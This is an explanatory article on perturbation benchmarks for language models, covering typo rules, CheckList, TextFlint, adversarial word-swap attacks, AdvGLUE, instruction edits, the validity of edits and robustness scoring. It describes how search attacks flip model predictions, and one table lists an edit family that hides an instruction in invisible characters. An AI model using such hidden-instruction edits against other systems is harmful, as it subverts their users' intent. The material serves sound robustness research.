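# Text perturbation benchmarks for language models and what they reveal about spurious correlations

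## What are text perturbations and spurious correlations?

A text perturbation is a controlled edit to a language model's input text, made to see how the edit affects the model's answer. A perturbation benchmark applies such edits to a whole test with known answers and counts how often the model still answers correctly. The count measures how well the model handles untidy input. Many researchers also take it as evidence of whether the model reaches its answers by reading the text or by relying on cues that happened to accompany the right answers in its training data.

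### Three kinds of edit

Take a one-line film review, which a model has to label as positive or negative, and a question with one known answer.

| Edit | Film review | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | The film was a delight from start to finish. (positive) | Which planet is closest to the Sun? (Mercury) |
| Surface edit | The flim was a delihgt from start to finish. (positive) | Wich planet is closest to teh Sun? (Mercury) |
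| Answer-changing edit | The film was a bore from start to finish. (negative) | Which planet is farthest from the Sun? (Neptune) |
| Meaning-removing edit | The was a from to. (no basis for an answer) | Which is closest to the? (no basis for an answer) |

A surface edit changes the spelling, spacing, layout or wording of a text and is meant to keep its meaning. Surface edits range from typos, the crudest kind, to full paraphrases ("From beginning to end, the film was delightful"). An answer-changing edit can be just as small, but it changes which answer is correct. A meaning-removing edit, such as deleting every noun, takes away information that a reader needs.

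The boundaries follow from a criterion that *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses to vet its surface edits. By this criterion, an edit preserves meaning if it neither changes the expected answer nor removes information needed to reach it. Answer-changing edits break the first condition, and meaning-removing edits break the second.

This criterion depends on the task. Replacing "film" with "play" in the review changes what the sentence describes but leaves it positive. If the task were to name what the reviewer saw, the same swap would change the answer. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, therefore distinguish edits that preserve the meaning from edits that preserve the label (the correct answer). Adding a distracting sentence to a passage changes what the passage says but can leave the answer to a question about it unchanged.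 They also point to evidence that many edits researchers assumed to be label-preserving changed the label or left human raters disagreeing about it.

### Robustness is not accuracy

Accuracy is the share of items a model gets right on the test as written. Robustness, in the sense that perturbation benchmarks measure, is the ability to answer correctly across edits. The survey by Wang, Wang and Yang writes this as robust accuracy. If *f* is the model and (*x′*, *y′*) is an altered text with its correct answer, drawn from a collection *D′* that differs from the training data, then

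robust accuracy = E₍ₓ′,ᵧ′₎∼D′ [ *f*(*x′*) = *y′* ],

which is simply the share of altered items that the model gets right.

The correct answer after an edit, *y′*, may differ from the original answer, *y*. A good model should keep its answer after a surface edit and change it after an answer-changing edit. Stability alone is therefore weak evidence that a model is good. A program that labels every review "positive" is perfectly stable under typos but mislabels the review that calls the film boring. Meaning-removing edits fit the formula badly because they leave no correct *y′*. If a model still answers "Mercury" to "Which is closest to the?", we need to explain why it gives the original answer to a question that no longer makes sense.

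Accuracy and robustness can rank models differently. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly as written and 72 after typos are added, while another answers 80 as written and 79 with typos. A typical leaderboard would rank the first model higher, but the second would be a better choice for users who often make typos. More generally, Romanou and colleagues point out that clean, fixed tests can overestimate how well a model performs on what people actually type.

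Some papers define robustness more broadly than others. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) includes safety and fairness, and covers changes in context and in the underlying data as well as in the input. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) limits the term to giving accurate and relevant responses when the input contains natural-language perturbations. A good score on inputs with typos is evidence of robustness only in this narrower sense.

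### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He He, 2022) gives a toy example with six film reviews. The three positive reviews end in an exclamation mark ("Definitely worth the watch!") and the three negative ones do not. Calling a review positive if it recommends the film sorts the six just as well as calling it positive if it ends in "!". Nothing in the data favours the first rule, which is the one a person would have in mind. The two rules give different labels only on a new review such as "Complete waste of two hours of my time!", which the second rule would wrongly label positive.

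The link between exclamation marks and praise is a spurious correlation, meaning an association between a feature of the text and the answer that holds in some data but does not determine the answer. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives the example of "the pizza was amazing" in a collection where reviewers happen to like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" are then associated with positive reviews. But other reviewers could easily dislike pizza, while hardly any would use "amazing" as a complaint. Changing the subject of the sentence also usually leaves the verdict unchanged, whereas changing the adjective can reverse it.

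A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a model has learned and uses. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey intended to standardize the field's terms, places the correlation in the data and the shortcut in the model. A model could train on He's six reviews and still classify reviews by the opinion they express, in which case the data would contain a spurious correlation but the model would have no shortcut. Finding a suspicious pattern in a dataset therefore doesn't show that a model relies on it.

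The same survey uses photographs of birds to distinguish two origins for such patterns. Waterbirds appear more often against water, so the link between background and species comes from the world. If only the waterbird photographs carried a photographer's signature, the link between signature and species would come from how someone collected the data. A model may learn either link, because training usually rewards correct labels however the model reaches them, and the irrelevant feature is sometimes easier to learn.

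Ordinary testing tends to miss a model's reliance on spurious correlations. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Its best-known example is an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses them elsewhere. Test pictures from the same source as the training pictures also show cows on grass, so a classifier that only detects grass scores well on them. Exposing the shortcut requires pictures of cows without grass, or grass without cows. An edit to a text can expose a shortcut in the same way, provided it changes the cue but not the correct answer, or the answer but not the cue.

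Researchers do not agree on what makes a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, coded 287 papers by what they meant by the term, allowing more than one sense per paper. In 44% of the papers, it meant that the correlation does not generalise to new data, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it is harmful, and in 18% that a human would not use it. Only 4% used the standard statistical definition, correlation without causation. The working definition above is closest to the first two senses. Causal definitions will matter later, in the discussion of what passing a test can prove.

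### The case of natural language inference

The classic example in text comes from natural language inference (NLI). A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. Given the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian", the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy" is neutral because it may well be true, but the premise neither entails nor contradicts it.

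That pair comes from MultiNLI, or MNLI, a dataset of 433,000 pairs. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the dataset, which draws on ten genres of written and spoken English, including travel guides, fiction and telephone calls. An earlier dataset, SNLI, used photograph captions. For both datasets, the researchers showed paid online workers a premise and asked them to write three new sentences: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. The workers therefore wrote each hypothesis with its label in mind.

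In 2018 two groups studied how this had affected the data by each training a classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without a premise, there is nothing for the hypothesis to follow from or contradict, so such a classifier should do little better than always predicting the most common label, which is right about 35% of the time.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a simple off-the-shelf program that considers only which words and pairs of adjacent words occur. It labelled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI correctly. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a neural network on ten NLI datasets. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, and scored 69.0% on SNLI and 55.5% on MNLI.

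This happened because workers who had many sentences to write took shortcuts. The quickest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction. Another quick way is to say that the person is asleep, which rules out nearly any activity in a photograph. For a neutral sentence, workers added a purpose or an adjective that the premise did not mention. For an entailed sentence, they used more general words, such as "animal" for "dog". Gururangan and colleagues named these traces annotation artefacts and suspected that some came from the instructions, since the worked example for SNLI turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors".

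None of the five words most closely tied to contradiction in MNLI appears in more than 8% of the contradicting hypotheses, so the classifier must have been adding up many small hints. Counterexamples are scarce. In the version of MNLI used in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), only 1,521 of 206,175 training pairs are entailments whose hypothesis contains one of the four negation words, so a model that equates "never" with contradiction is rarely penalized for it during training. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that the link between negation and contradiction holds in crowdsourced text but not in text produced under more natural conditions.

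*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes between two kinds of spurious feature. A director's name in a film review can be replaced without changing the verdict, whereas a negation word in NLI is needed to find the answer but does not settle it alone. Unlike an exclamation mark, "never" should therefore affect a good model's prediction, but the model goes wrong if it relies on that word and ignores the premise.

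To test whether the NLI models of the time had this fault, and not only whether the data allowed it, Gururangan and colleagues split the test pairs into "easy" ones, which their word-based classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. One of the best models then available, which saw the premises as well as the hypotheses, scored 87.6% on the easy part of MNLI's in-genre test set and 64.1% on the hard part. The gap is large, but the pairs the classifier got wrong may also be harder for other reasons.

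*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It reports that RoBERTa, an older language model, scored below chance on the hard hypotheses when the premises contained no useful information. Guessing would have scored at chance, so something in the hypotheses was leading the model to wrong answers. A test set called HANS tests for a related tendency to treat a hypothesis as entailed because all its words occur in the premise.

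The 2018 results concern small models trained on one dataset at a time, and they do not show how a current model handles the word "never". The same kind of artefact, however, also appears in text written by language models. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral instead of human workers. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses then reached between 86% and 96% accuracy, compared with 72% on the human-written version. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared more than 10,000 times in the GPT-4 training data, usually as a contradiction. All three models are now old, and the finding concerns the text they write rather than how they answer, but it means that synthetic data can carry stronger cues than the human data it replaces.

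### Surface cues and concept-level correlations

"Never" and names are both surface cues, which are features that a text search could find. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) show a classifier that labelled a disappointed review of a Spielberg film as positive. When they changed only "Spielberg" to "Lee" or "Scott", the label switched to negative, which had been correct from the start.

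A concept-level correlation involves a property that many different wordings can share, such as topic, formality or implied religion. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, illustrate this with restaurant reviews. Most of the training reviews that mention food, such as burgers and salsa, are positive. The model then predicts that a complaint about an "overdressed and underwhelming" Thai steak is positive because it is about food, even though the words "Thai steak" never occurred in training. They explain that language models represent expressions of the same concept with similar lists of numbers, so what a model learns about salsa also affects its predictions about steak.

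These two kinds of cue respond differently to edits. Replacing "Spielberg" removes the cue, so a prediction that relied on it may change. Misspelling "steak", or rewriting "Thai steak" as "Thai-style beef", leaves a review that is still about food, so the model may give the same answer for the same bad reason. If the review really is positive, a perturbation benchmark would record that answer as a success, even though the model relied on a shortcut.

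## How are perturbation benchmarks built, and which edits do they cover?

A benchmark can expose a shortcut only if one of its edits changes the cue that the shortcut uses. Random typos would rarely fall on the name "Spielberg" in a film review, so a benchmark made of typos could easily miss a classifier's reliance on that name. The shortcuts a benchmark can expose therefore depend on who chose its edits and what they assumed.

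The table below shows how each of the main methods could alter the review "The film was a delight from start to finish". The altered versions are illustrative and do not come from the benchmarks.

| Method | Result | Who picks the edit | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rule | The film was a deilght from start to finish. | Researchers write the rule, and chance picks the word | Readers cope with small slips |
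| Hand-written test | I can't say I loved the film. | A tester with a particular skill in mind | The tester knows which skills matter |
| Toolkit | @Smith The film was a delight from start to finish. | A tester, from a menu | The menu covers the important kinds of edit |
| Search attack | The film was a hoot from start to finish. | A program, guided by the model's responses | The permitted replacements keep the answer |
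| Edit to the instruction | The review stays the same, but "Classify this review" becomes "Clasify this reveiw" | Usually a search program | Users word and type their instructions differently |
| Shared catalogue | Thefilm was a delight from start to finish. | A tester, from a list of named edits | Fixed definitions make studies comparable |

### Fixed rules for typos and word noise

The simplest method applies fixed rules to existing test items. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) uses 14 rules, seven for characters and seven for words. A character rule picks a word at random and then, for example, inserts a letter, swaps two neighbouring letters, or replaces a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. The insertion and deletion rules apply only to words of at least three characters and never change the first or last position.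 Another rule uses Wikipedia's list of common misspellings.

The word rules delete or repeat a word, replace words with synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet, shuffle a run of words, change the tense, or make the verb disagree with its subject ("What do a barometer measure?"). One rule adds or removes a negation. This is an answer-changing edit rather than a typo, because "What planet is not known as the 'red' planet?" has different correct answers from the original. Deleting a word can be a meaning-removing edit, depending on the word.

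Moradi and Samwald wanted to imitate ordinary noise. They argue that attacks designed to fool a model are worst cases that seldom occur in practice. Their rules for altering text don't depend on the model being tested, so researchers can test any model on the same altered items.

In Moradi and Samwald's 2021 tests of now-outdated models, a single character edit per text lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews by an average of 18.4 percentage points, but lowered that of ELMo, an older and generally weaker model, by only 11.2. They suggest that typos affected ELMo less because it builds its representation of a word from the characters. If so, a typo test partly measures how a model processes spelling, which has little to do with whether it relies on spurious correlations.

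HELM, a broad evaluation suite from Stanford University, includes milder edits of the same type, such as lower-case letters, extra spaces and common misspellings. It applies them to questions it already uses to measure accuracy, on the assumption that they would not change any reader's answer.

### Tests that people write by hand

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took a different approach from software engineering, where testers often check what a program does without looking at its code. Their method, CheckList, gives the tester a grid to fill in. The rows are capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation, names, the order of events and fairness. The columns are types of test:

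- A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple new sentences with known answers, all aimed at one behaviour.
- An *invariance test* makes an edit that should leave the prediction alone, such as changing "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline.
- A *directional expectation test* makes an edit that should move the prediction in a known direction. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet, for instance, should not make its sentiment more positive.

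Invariance and directional tests compare a model's predictions before and after an edit, so they work on unlabelled texts. Many invariance tests use surface edits, though swapping Cuba for Canada in a tweet changes its meaning while preserving its label. Some directional tests use answer-changing edits. For example, if a model correctly judges two questions to be duplicates, replacing "England" with "Turkey" in one of them should change its answer from yes to no.

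Templates make test sentences faster to write. For example, a tester writes "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and lists words for each slot, and the software produces every combination. Three negations, four verbs and five things give 60 sentences. A language model can suggest more words, which the tester then sorts.

The results from 2019 and 2020 show why simple tests can reveal more than a large dataset. BERT, a widely used model at the time, correctly classified 91.5% of the film reviews that contained a negation, but failed 84.8% of simple test sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Full reviews probably contain other signs of the verdict, which the template removes, so a model can often classify the reviews correctly without handling the negation.

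In another template, a version of BERT trained for reading comprehension read sentences of the form "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and then had to say who was a doctor. When the woman was the doctor, the model wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When the man was the doctor, it wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", it wrongly picked the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5% of the time. Since only the names and the occupation varied, these errors are hard to explain except as a shortcut based on an association between gender and occupation.

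### A list tests only what its authors thought of

The doctor test worked because somebody suspected that gender might matter. Ribeiro and colleagues describe their list of capabilities as a starting point, not an exhaustive list. They also warn against reading too much into a pass. The commercial systems they tested correctly labelled sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, which shows only that they were not unfair enough to fail a very simple test.

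What CheckList tests cover depends heavily on who writes them. The Microsoft team behind a commercial sentiment system spent about five hours with CheckList and found many new bugs, even though they had already tested the system extensively. They also came up with tests that had not occurred to Ribeiro and colleagues, such as sentiment inside hashtags ("#IHateYou"), implied negation ("I wish it was good"), and complaints that depend on what a customer expects ("There was no AC").

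In the second exercise, 18 people with experience in the field each had two hours to test the same model, a version of BERT trained to detect duplicate questions. Six worked without guidance, six received short descriptions of the capabilities, and six received the descriptions and the template software.

| Average per person | No guidance | Descriptions | Descriptions and templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
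| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The groups were small, but the gap between them was wide, and most of it appeared as soon as people read a list of things to consider. The people without guidance mostly tested typos and vocabulary, and they found less than half as many serious faults as the people with guidance.

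### Toolkits with many edits

To cover more kinds of edits, Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021) built *TextFlint*, which offers 20 edits for any task and 60 for particular tasks. They used it to turn 24 well-known datasets into 6,903 test sets. Many of the edits draw on linguistics. Some change word forms, by adding contractions or changing tense, and others change syntax, by swapping a phrase for another of the same type. Others break the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which include being relevant and saying no more than necessary, for example by adding an irrelevant sentence. Some edits imitate machine errors, such as a scanner reading "like" as "l1ke".

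Several task-specific edits target known shortcuts. One edit for natural language inference produces pairs such as "The judges heard the actors resigned" and "The judges heard the actors." The premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it, so the pair tests for the same shortcut as HANS.

The choice of edit greatly affected the results. Gui and colleagues tested ten models of the period on finding names in news text. The average score fell only from 91.1 to 89.5 out of 100 when they joined several texts into one, but it fell to 65.1 when they wrote out acronyms in full. The models would have looked robust on the first result alone. They conclude that the main weaknesses in a particular task can be hard to find with generic edits.

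*Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) combines rule-based edits, attacks and ready-made test sets in one toolkit. It also includes subpopulations, which are parts of a dataset that a tester selects without editing anything, such as reviews of fewer than 50 words or the "hard" NLI pairs that Gururangan and colleagues separated from the "easy" ones.

Having so many options makes it hard to choose which tests to run, a problem Goel and colleagues call a paradox of choice. Existing tools help people write a test but offer little guidance on which one to run next. Goel and colleagues suggest starting from the task, the purpose of the evaluation, the available resources and the results of earlier tests, but acknowledge that no single approach solves the problem. In a three-hour trial with a commercial sentiment team at the software company Salesforce, they ran 172 tests and found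 that performance dropped on 12 of them, by up to 18%. The team mainly wanted to measure bias, and a team with a different aim would probably have chosen different tests.

### Attacks that search for a failure

An adversarial attack leaves part of the choice to a program, which tries many edits and keeps those that make the model fail. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, built a toolkit called RobTest that includes such attacks. The common version needs only the model's confidence in its answers. It first scores each word by how much the model's confidence depends on it:

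importance of word *i* = *p*(*y* | *x*) − *p*(*y* | *x* with word *i* masked),

where *x* is the text, *y* the correct label and *p* the model's confidence in that label. Applied to the film review, with invented numbers, the search runs as follows:

1. The model reads the original review and gives "positive" a confidence of 0.98.
2. The program masks each word in turn. Without "delight" the confidence is 0.55, and without "finish" it is 0.97.
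3. The program ranks the words by importance. "Delight" comes first with 0.43, far ahead of "finish" with 0.01.
4. It tries the permitted replacements for "delight". "Joy" gives 0.95 and "hoot" gives 0.62, so it keeps "hoot".
5. If the label has not flipped, the program moves to the next word in the ranking. It stops when the label flips or when it reaches a limit on the number of changes.

This search is "greedy": it takes the best replacement at each step and never goes back. It finds failures much faster than random edits would. But it concentrates on the words that matter most to the model, including those that *should* matter. If the model fails on "hoot", it more likely failed to recognise the word as praise than relied on a shortcut. A director's name at the top of the ranking would suggest a shortcut much more strongly. The ranking in step 3 may therefore be more useful for studying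 spurious correlations than the number of successful attacks.

The program selects which word to change, but it is also limited by a hand-chosen list, because people choose the kinds of change it can make. Chen and colleagues chose eight kinds and illustrate them on the sentence "I watch a smart, sweet and playful romantic comedy."

| Kind of edit in RobTest | What happens to the sentence |
| --- | --- |
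| Typo | "sweet and" becomes "swet adn" |
| Look-alike characters | "smart" becomes "ŝmârt" |
| Sound-alike spelling | "watch" becomes "wotch" |
| Synonym | "playful" becomes "naughty" |
| Word that fits the context | "comedy" becomes "teleplay" |
| Inflection | "comedy" becomes "comedies" |
| Syntax | "In my eyes will be a witty, sweet romantic comedy." |
| Distraction | The sentence gains the ending "True is not False." |

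They chose types of edits that imitate those of real users or attackers, that researchers had long studied, and that differ from one another. Even in these examples, "naughty" is a doubtful synonym for "playful".

RobTest reports average-case accuracy, which is closer to what an ordinary user would experience, and worst-case accuracy, which is closer to what a persistent attacker could cause. The two can differ widely. In one test, RobTest made random typos in film reviews, changing about 5% of the characters, and produced at least 100 versions of each review. RoBERTa classified 90.1% of the versions correctly on average, but it got every version right for only 35.5% of the reviews.

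AdvGLUE is the best-known benchmark built from attacks. In *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), Wang, Xu and colleagues applied 14 attack methods to five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. Some methods swap words for synonyms or misspell them ("foolish" becomes "fo01ish"), some restructure the sentence, and some append a meaningless web link. The benchmark also includes examples that people wrote for earlier tests, such as CheckList. The test set has 4,978 items.

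To build AdvGLUE, Wang and colleagues attacked BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They kept an example only if all three got it wrong, assuming that such examples reveal weaknesses that models share. ELECTRA, which was not used in the attacks, averaged 93.2 on GLUE but only 41.7 on AdvGLUE, so the weaknesses carried over to at least some other models of the time.

This selection also affects how to read the scores. A newly trained BERT scored below random guessing on AdvGLUE, which is less surprising given that most of the items were chosen because other versions of BERT got them wrong. A high score from a much newer model may only mean that it makes different mistakes.

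### Edits to the instruction

The benchmarks described so far alter the item that the model has to judge. Chatbot users also write instructions, and one instruction may apply to thousands of items. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore makes adversarial edits to the instruction and leaves the items unchanged. The benchmark was originally called PromptBench, a name now used for a broader evaluation library.

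If *P* is the instruction, *x* an item with correct answer *y*, *D* the dataset and *f* the model, the attack looks for the change *δ* that does the most damage over the whole dataset:

max over *δ* in *C* of Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∈D *L*( *f*([*P* + *δ*, *x*]), *y* ).

Here *L* measures how wrong the model's response is, and *C* is the set of changes the researchers allow. The sum distinguishes this from the attack on a single review, because one altered instruction has to cause errors on many items at once.

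Zhu and colleagues allow typos, word replacements and irrelevant additions such as "and true is true". They also wrote instructions in six other languages and translated them into English, to imitate how people from different countries might phrase a request. This gave 4,788 altered instructions for 13 datasets. They say the attacks simulate users' natural mistakes, but searching for the most damaging mistake overstates how error-prone users are.

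On the models of 2023, replacing words did the most harm, lowering scores by about a third on average. Adding three worked examples to the instruction reduced the damage. GPT-4 lost only 8% of its score and ChatGPT 18%, but the comparison isn't quite fair because searching for attacks on GPT-4 was too expensive, so Zhu and colleagues tested it with instructions that had worked against ChatGPT. *PromptBench* (2023), the later library, also found all its models vulnerable to such instructions, with ChatGPT and GPT-4 the most robust.

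Tests that reword only the instruction are of limited use for detecting shortcuts, because changing "Classify this review" leaves every cue in the review intact. A model that labels all food reviews positive could pass such a test perfectly.

### A shared catalogue of edits

"Typos" can mean very different things in different benchmarks. Moradi and Samwald start with one error per text, and some of their rules leave the ends of words unchanged. CheckList swaps a character with its neighbour. RobTest's heavier settings alter more than half of the characters. If one study reports that typos lower a model's score by 5 points and another reports 20, the difference may come from the models or from the typos.

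Tran (2026), in *perturber*, addresses this problem. Developed at IBM Research, perturber is a piece of software that takes a text, applies one named edit and returns the result. It runs no tests and computes no scores. Its catalogue defines 68 edits in 11 families:

| Family | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Control | Return the text unchanged |
| Words | Confuse "their" and "there" |
| Characters | Replace letters with identical-looking ones from another alphabet |
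| Formatting | Double some of the spaces |
| Schema | Reorder the fields in a formal description of the output |
| Normalisation | Change straight quotation marks to curly ones |
| Padding | Add blank lines before and after the text |
| Context | Put an urgent or emotional phrase in front |
| Paraphrase | Rewrite the text in a formal, casual or legal style |
| Reasoning | Present the premises in another order |
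| Adversarial | Hide an instruction in invisible characters |

Most of these edits involve no language model and are exactly repeatable. The user supplies a seed, a number that fixes all random choices, so two laboratories that use the same edit, settings and seed get the same altered text. The paraphrases are less reproducible because a language model writes them and may write something else next time. When edits are combined, their order can change the result. Capitalising the words in "hello world" and then joining them gives "HelloWorld", while joining them first gives "Helloworld".

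Identical edits also make it possible to compare results item by item, which can reveal effects that don't show up in an average. Tran applied the catalogue to ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions. Swapping easily confused words barely changed any model's accuracy, but around 50 answers changed for each model, some from right to wrong and some from wrong to right. Doubling some spaces in a question about which object is opaque changed one model's answer from a brick wall to stained glass windows.

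A shared definition makes results comparable, but the list of edits may still be incomplete. Tran chose the 68 edits and marked eight as outside the normal scope because they add hidden instructions or otherwise change the task. Users decide which of the rest to run. If two studies use only the spacing and spelling edits, their results will agree, but both will leave the same kinds of edits untested. The list also includes a change of style, which alters formality and so affects at least one concept-level cue that typos leave intact.

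### Does the right answer survive the edit?

All these methods depend on knowing the correct answer after the edit. If an edit changes the answer and nobody notices, the benchmark marks sensible responses wrong. This makes the model look more fragile than it is and gives false evidence that it relies on a shortcut.

Search attacks are especially prone to this error because a program that looks for edits that flip the model's answer will also find edits that should flip it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a positive review beginning "I love the way that it took chances". An attack changed "love" to "hate", the model changed its answer to negative, and the attack counted as a success.

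Hired annotators checked the output of three attack methods. Only 31.5% of the typo edits, 25.5% of the context-based replacements and 20.0% of the synonym edits were valid, meaning they kept both the label and the content that determines it. To measure how validity changes with the amount of editing, three annotators also judged 50 edits that had fooled the model for each combination tested.

| Share of valid edits | 5% changed | 30% changed | 80% changed |
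| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typos | 96% | 26% | 2% |
| Sound-alike spelling | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Inflection | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Synonyms | 44% | 20% | 14% |
| Words that fit the context | 46% | 32% | 6% |

The percentages in the top row refer to characters for the two kinds of misspelling and to words for the other edits. Light typos are safe, as are changes of inflection at any percentage, but replacing words is risky even at the lowest percentage. Because the annotators saw only successful attacks, the figures give little indication of how often a randomly chosen synonym spoils a text, but they do show how far one can trust a count of successful attacks.

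Chen and colleagues respond by giving light edits more weight. They compute a robustness score *θ* at each level of editing, from the heaviest (*θ*₁) to the lightest (*θ*ₙ), start with *V*₁ = *θ*₁, and then repeatedly calculate

*V*ₜ = *β* *V*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *β*) *θ*ₜ.

At the chosen value of *β* = 0.5, the lightest edits make up half of the final score. This reduces the influence of garbled texts, but it treats all kinds of edit alike. Based on the table, it would probably be too lenient on synonyms, because more than half of even the lightest successful synonym edits were invalid.

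AdvGLUE relies on human filtering instead. Workers first had to label at least 85% of 20 practice examples correctly. Five of them then labelled each altered text, which stayed in the benchmark only if at least four chose the original label. Wang and colleagues report that around 90% of the machine-made examples failed because the edits changed the meaning or misled the annotators.

Their more detailed figures suggest a less severe problem. Automatic filters removed about 60 to 80% of the examples before anyone read them, either because they did not fool all three models or because they changed more than 15% of the words. An example that fools only one model may still be valid. Of the examples that people did read, about 30 to 40% failed because the annotators disagreed and 20 to 30% because the label had changed. People therefore rejected about 50 to 70% of the examples they read, which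 is still high enough to cast doubt on any attack benchmark without a human check.

Wang and colleagues did not filter the examples that people had written or those that only add a distraction, because they considered these valid by design or already checked by earlier projects. Even among the filtered examples, a single annotator matched the majority label only 85 to 92% of the time, depending on the task, so a model that scores 90% may have little room left to improve.

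Rule-based edits need checking too, though mainly when they change words. Moradi and Samwald manually reviewed the texts produced by their deletion, negation and synonym rules. They corrected the label where the answer had changed and discarded texts that no longer made sense, until they had 200 usable items for each dataset. This took about a minute per text, which explains why few benchmarks check every text.

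They then asked 20 people to judge samples of the altered texts alongside the originals. For the edits they considered safe, which included all the character edits, repeated words and changes of tense, 94% of the texts were understandable and kept their meaning. For deletion, negation, synonyms and changed word order, only 39% of the texts still made sense with the original label, 12% made sense but needed a new label, and 49% no longer made sense.

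Word-order changes belonged to the risky group in the user study, but Moradi and Samwald had not filtered those texts before testing the models. BERT's score for finding names fell from 92.6 to 70.7 after they shuffled words, and some of that fall may have come from sentences that people could not have handled either.

Other benchmarks instead check whether people find the edited text acceptable or plausible. Zhu and colleagues report that at least 85% of the people they asked found the altered instructions acceptable. Gui and colleagues had three native speakers rate texts for plausibility and grammar from 1 to 5. Replacing words with their opposites lowered these ratings only slightly, because "The film was a bore" is just as plausible and grammatical as "The film was a delight". A good rating therefore doesn't mean that the original label still applies.

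An automatic filter that keeps only fluent text will discard a sentence with two typos, even though any reader would understand it. Chen and colleagues compared filters based on grammar, fluency and similarity of meaning with their annotators' judgements. None consistently matched those judgements, and the amount of editing was a better guide to them.

Researchers now also use language models as judges, which costs far less than hiring people. Tran gave Llama-3.3-70B 313 pairs of texts, each an original and an altered version, and asked whether the two meant the same. A judge could score well by approving texts that had hardly changed, so Tran also measured how many characters each edit altered. The judge approved every formatting, normalisation and padding edit, and 74% of the word edits. Its approval rate averaged 67% across all edits meant to preserve meaning and 15% across those that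 add or change content, so it can evidently tell the two groups apart.

The judge's individual verdicts are harder to verify. The 313 pairs come from only six original texts, and Tran did not compare the verdicts with those of human raters. The judge gave low marks to the character edits, which Tran considers harmless because a reader can still recover the text. It also approved a rewording of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which is almost certainly a different question. Romanou and colleagues report that a much higher share of Brittlebench's edits, 99.8%, preserve meaning, but the reliability of that figure also depends on the judge used.

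## How is robustness scored, and how do current models do?

Researchers can score a model's answers on a benchmark in several ways, and the same answers can look like a minor weakness under one score and a serious one under another. The invented example below shows one model's answers to four questions, each asked in five versions, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Question | As written | Typos | Extra spaces | Quotation marks | Paraphrase | Share correct |
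| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% |

### Drops, worst cases and rankings

The most common score is the average drop in accuracy. This model gets 75% right on the original text and averages about 56% over the four edits, so it loses about 19 points. Gains and losses cancel out in this score, so an edit that turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right produces a drop of zero.

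HELM, like RobTest, has a worst-case score, which credits the model with an item only if it answers every version correctly. If *Yᵢⱼ* is 1 when the model answers version *j* of item *i* correctly and 0 otherwise, then over *N* items

worst-case accuracy = (1/*N*) Σᵢ minⱼ *Yᵢⱼ*.

Only question A passes, so the score is 25%, even though no single edit lowered accuracy below 50%. The worst-case score matters to anyone who needs a model to give the same answer however a user phrases the question. Adding more edited versions of each question can lower this score but never raise it, so worst-case scores from suites with different numbers of edits are not comparable.

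Prompt wording can greatly affect a model's score. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a result in which Llama-2-70B-chat, an older model, scored only 9.4% with the worst prompt, 45 points below its score with the best.

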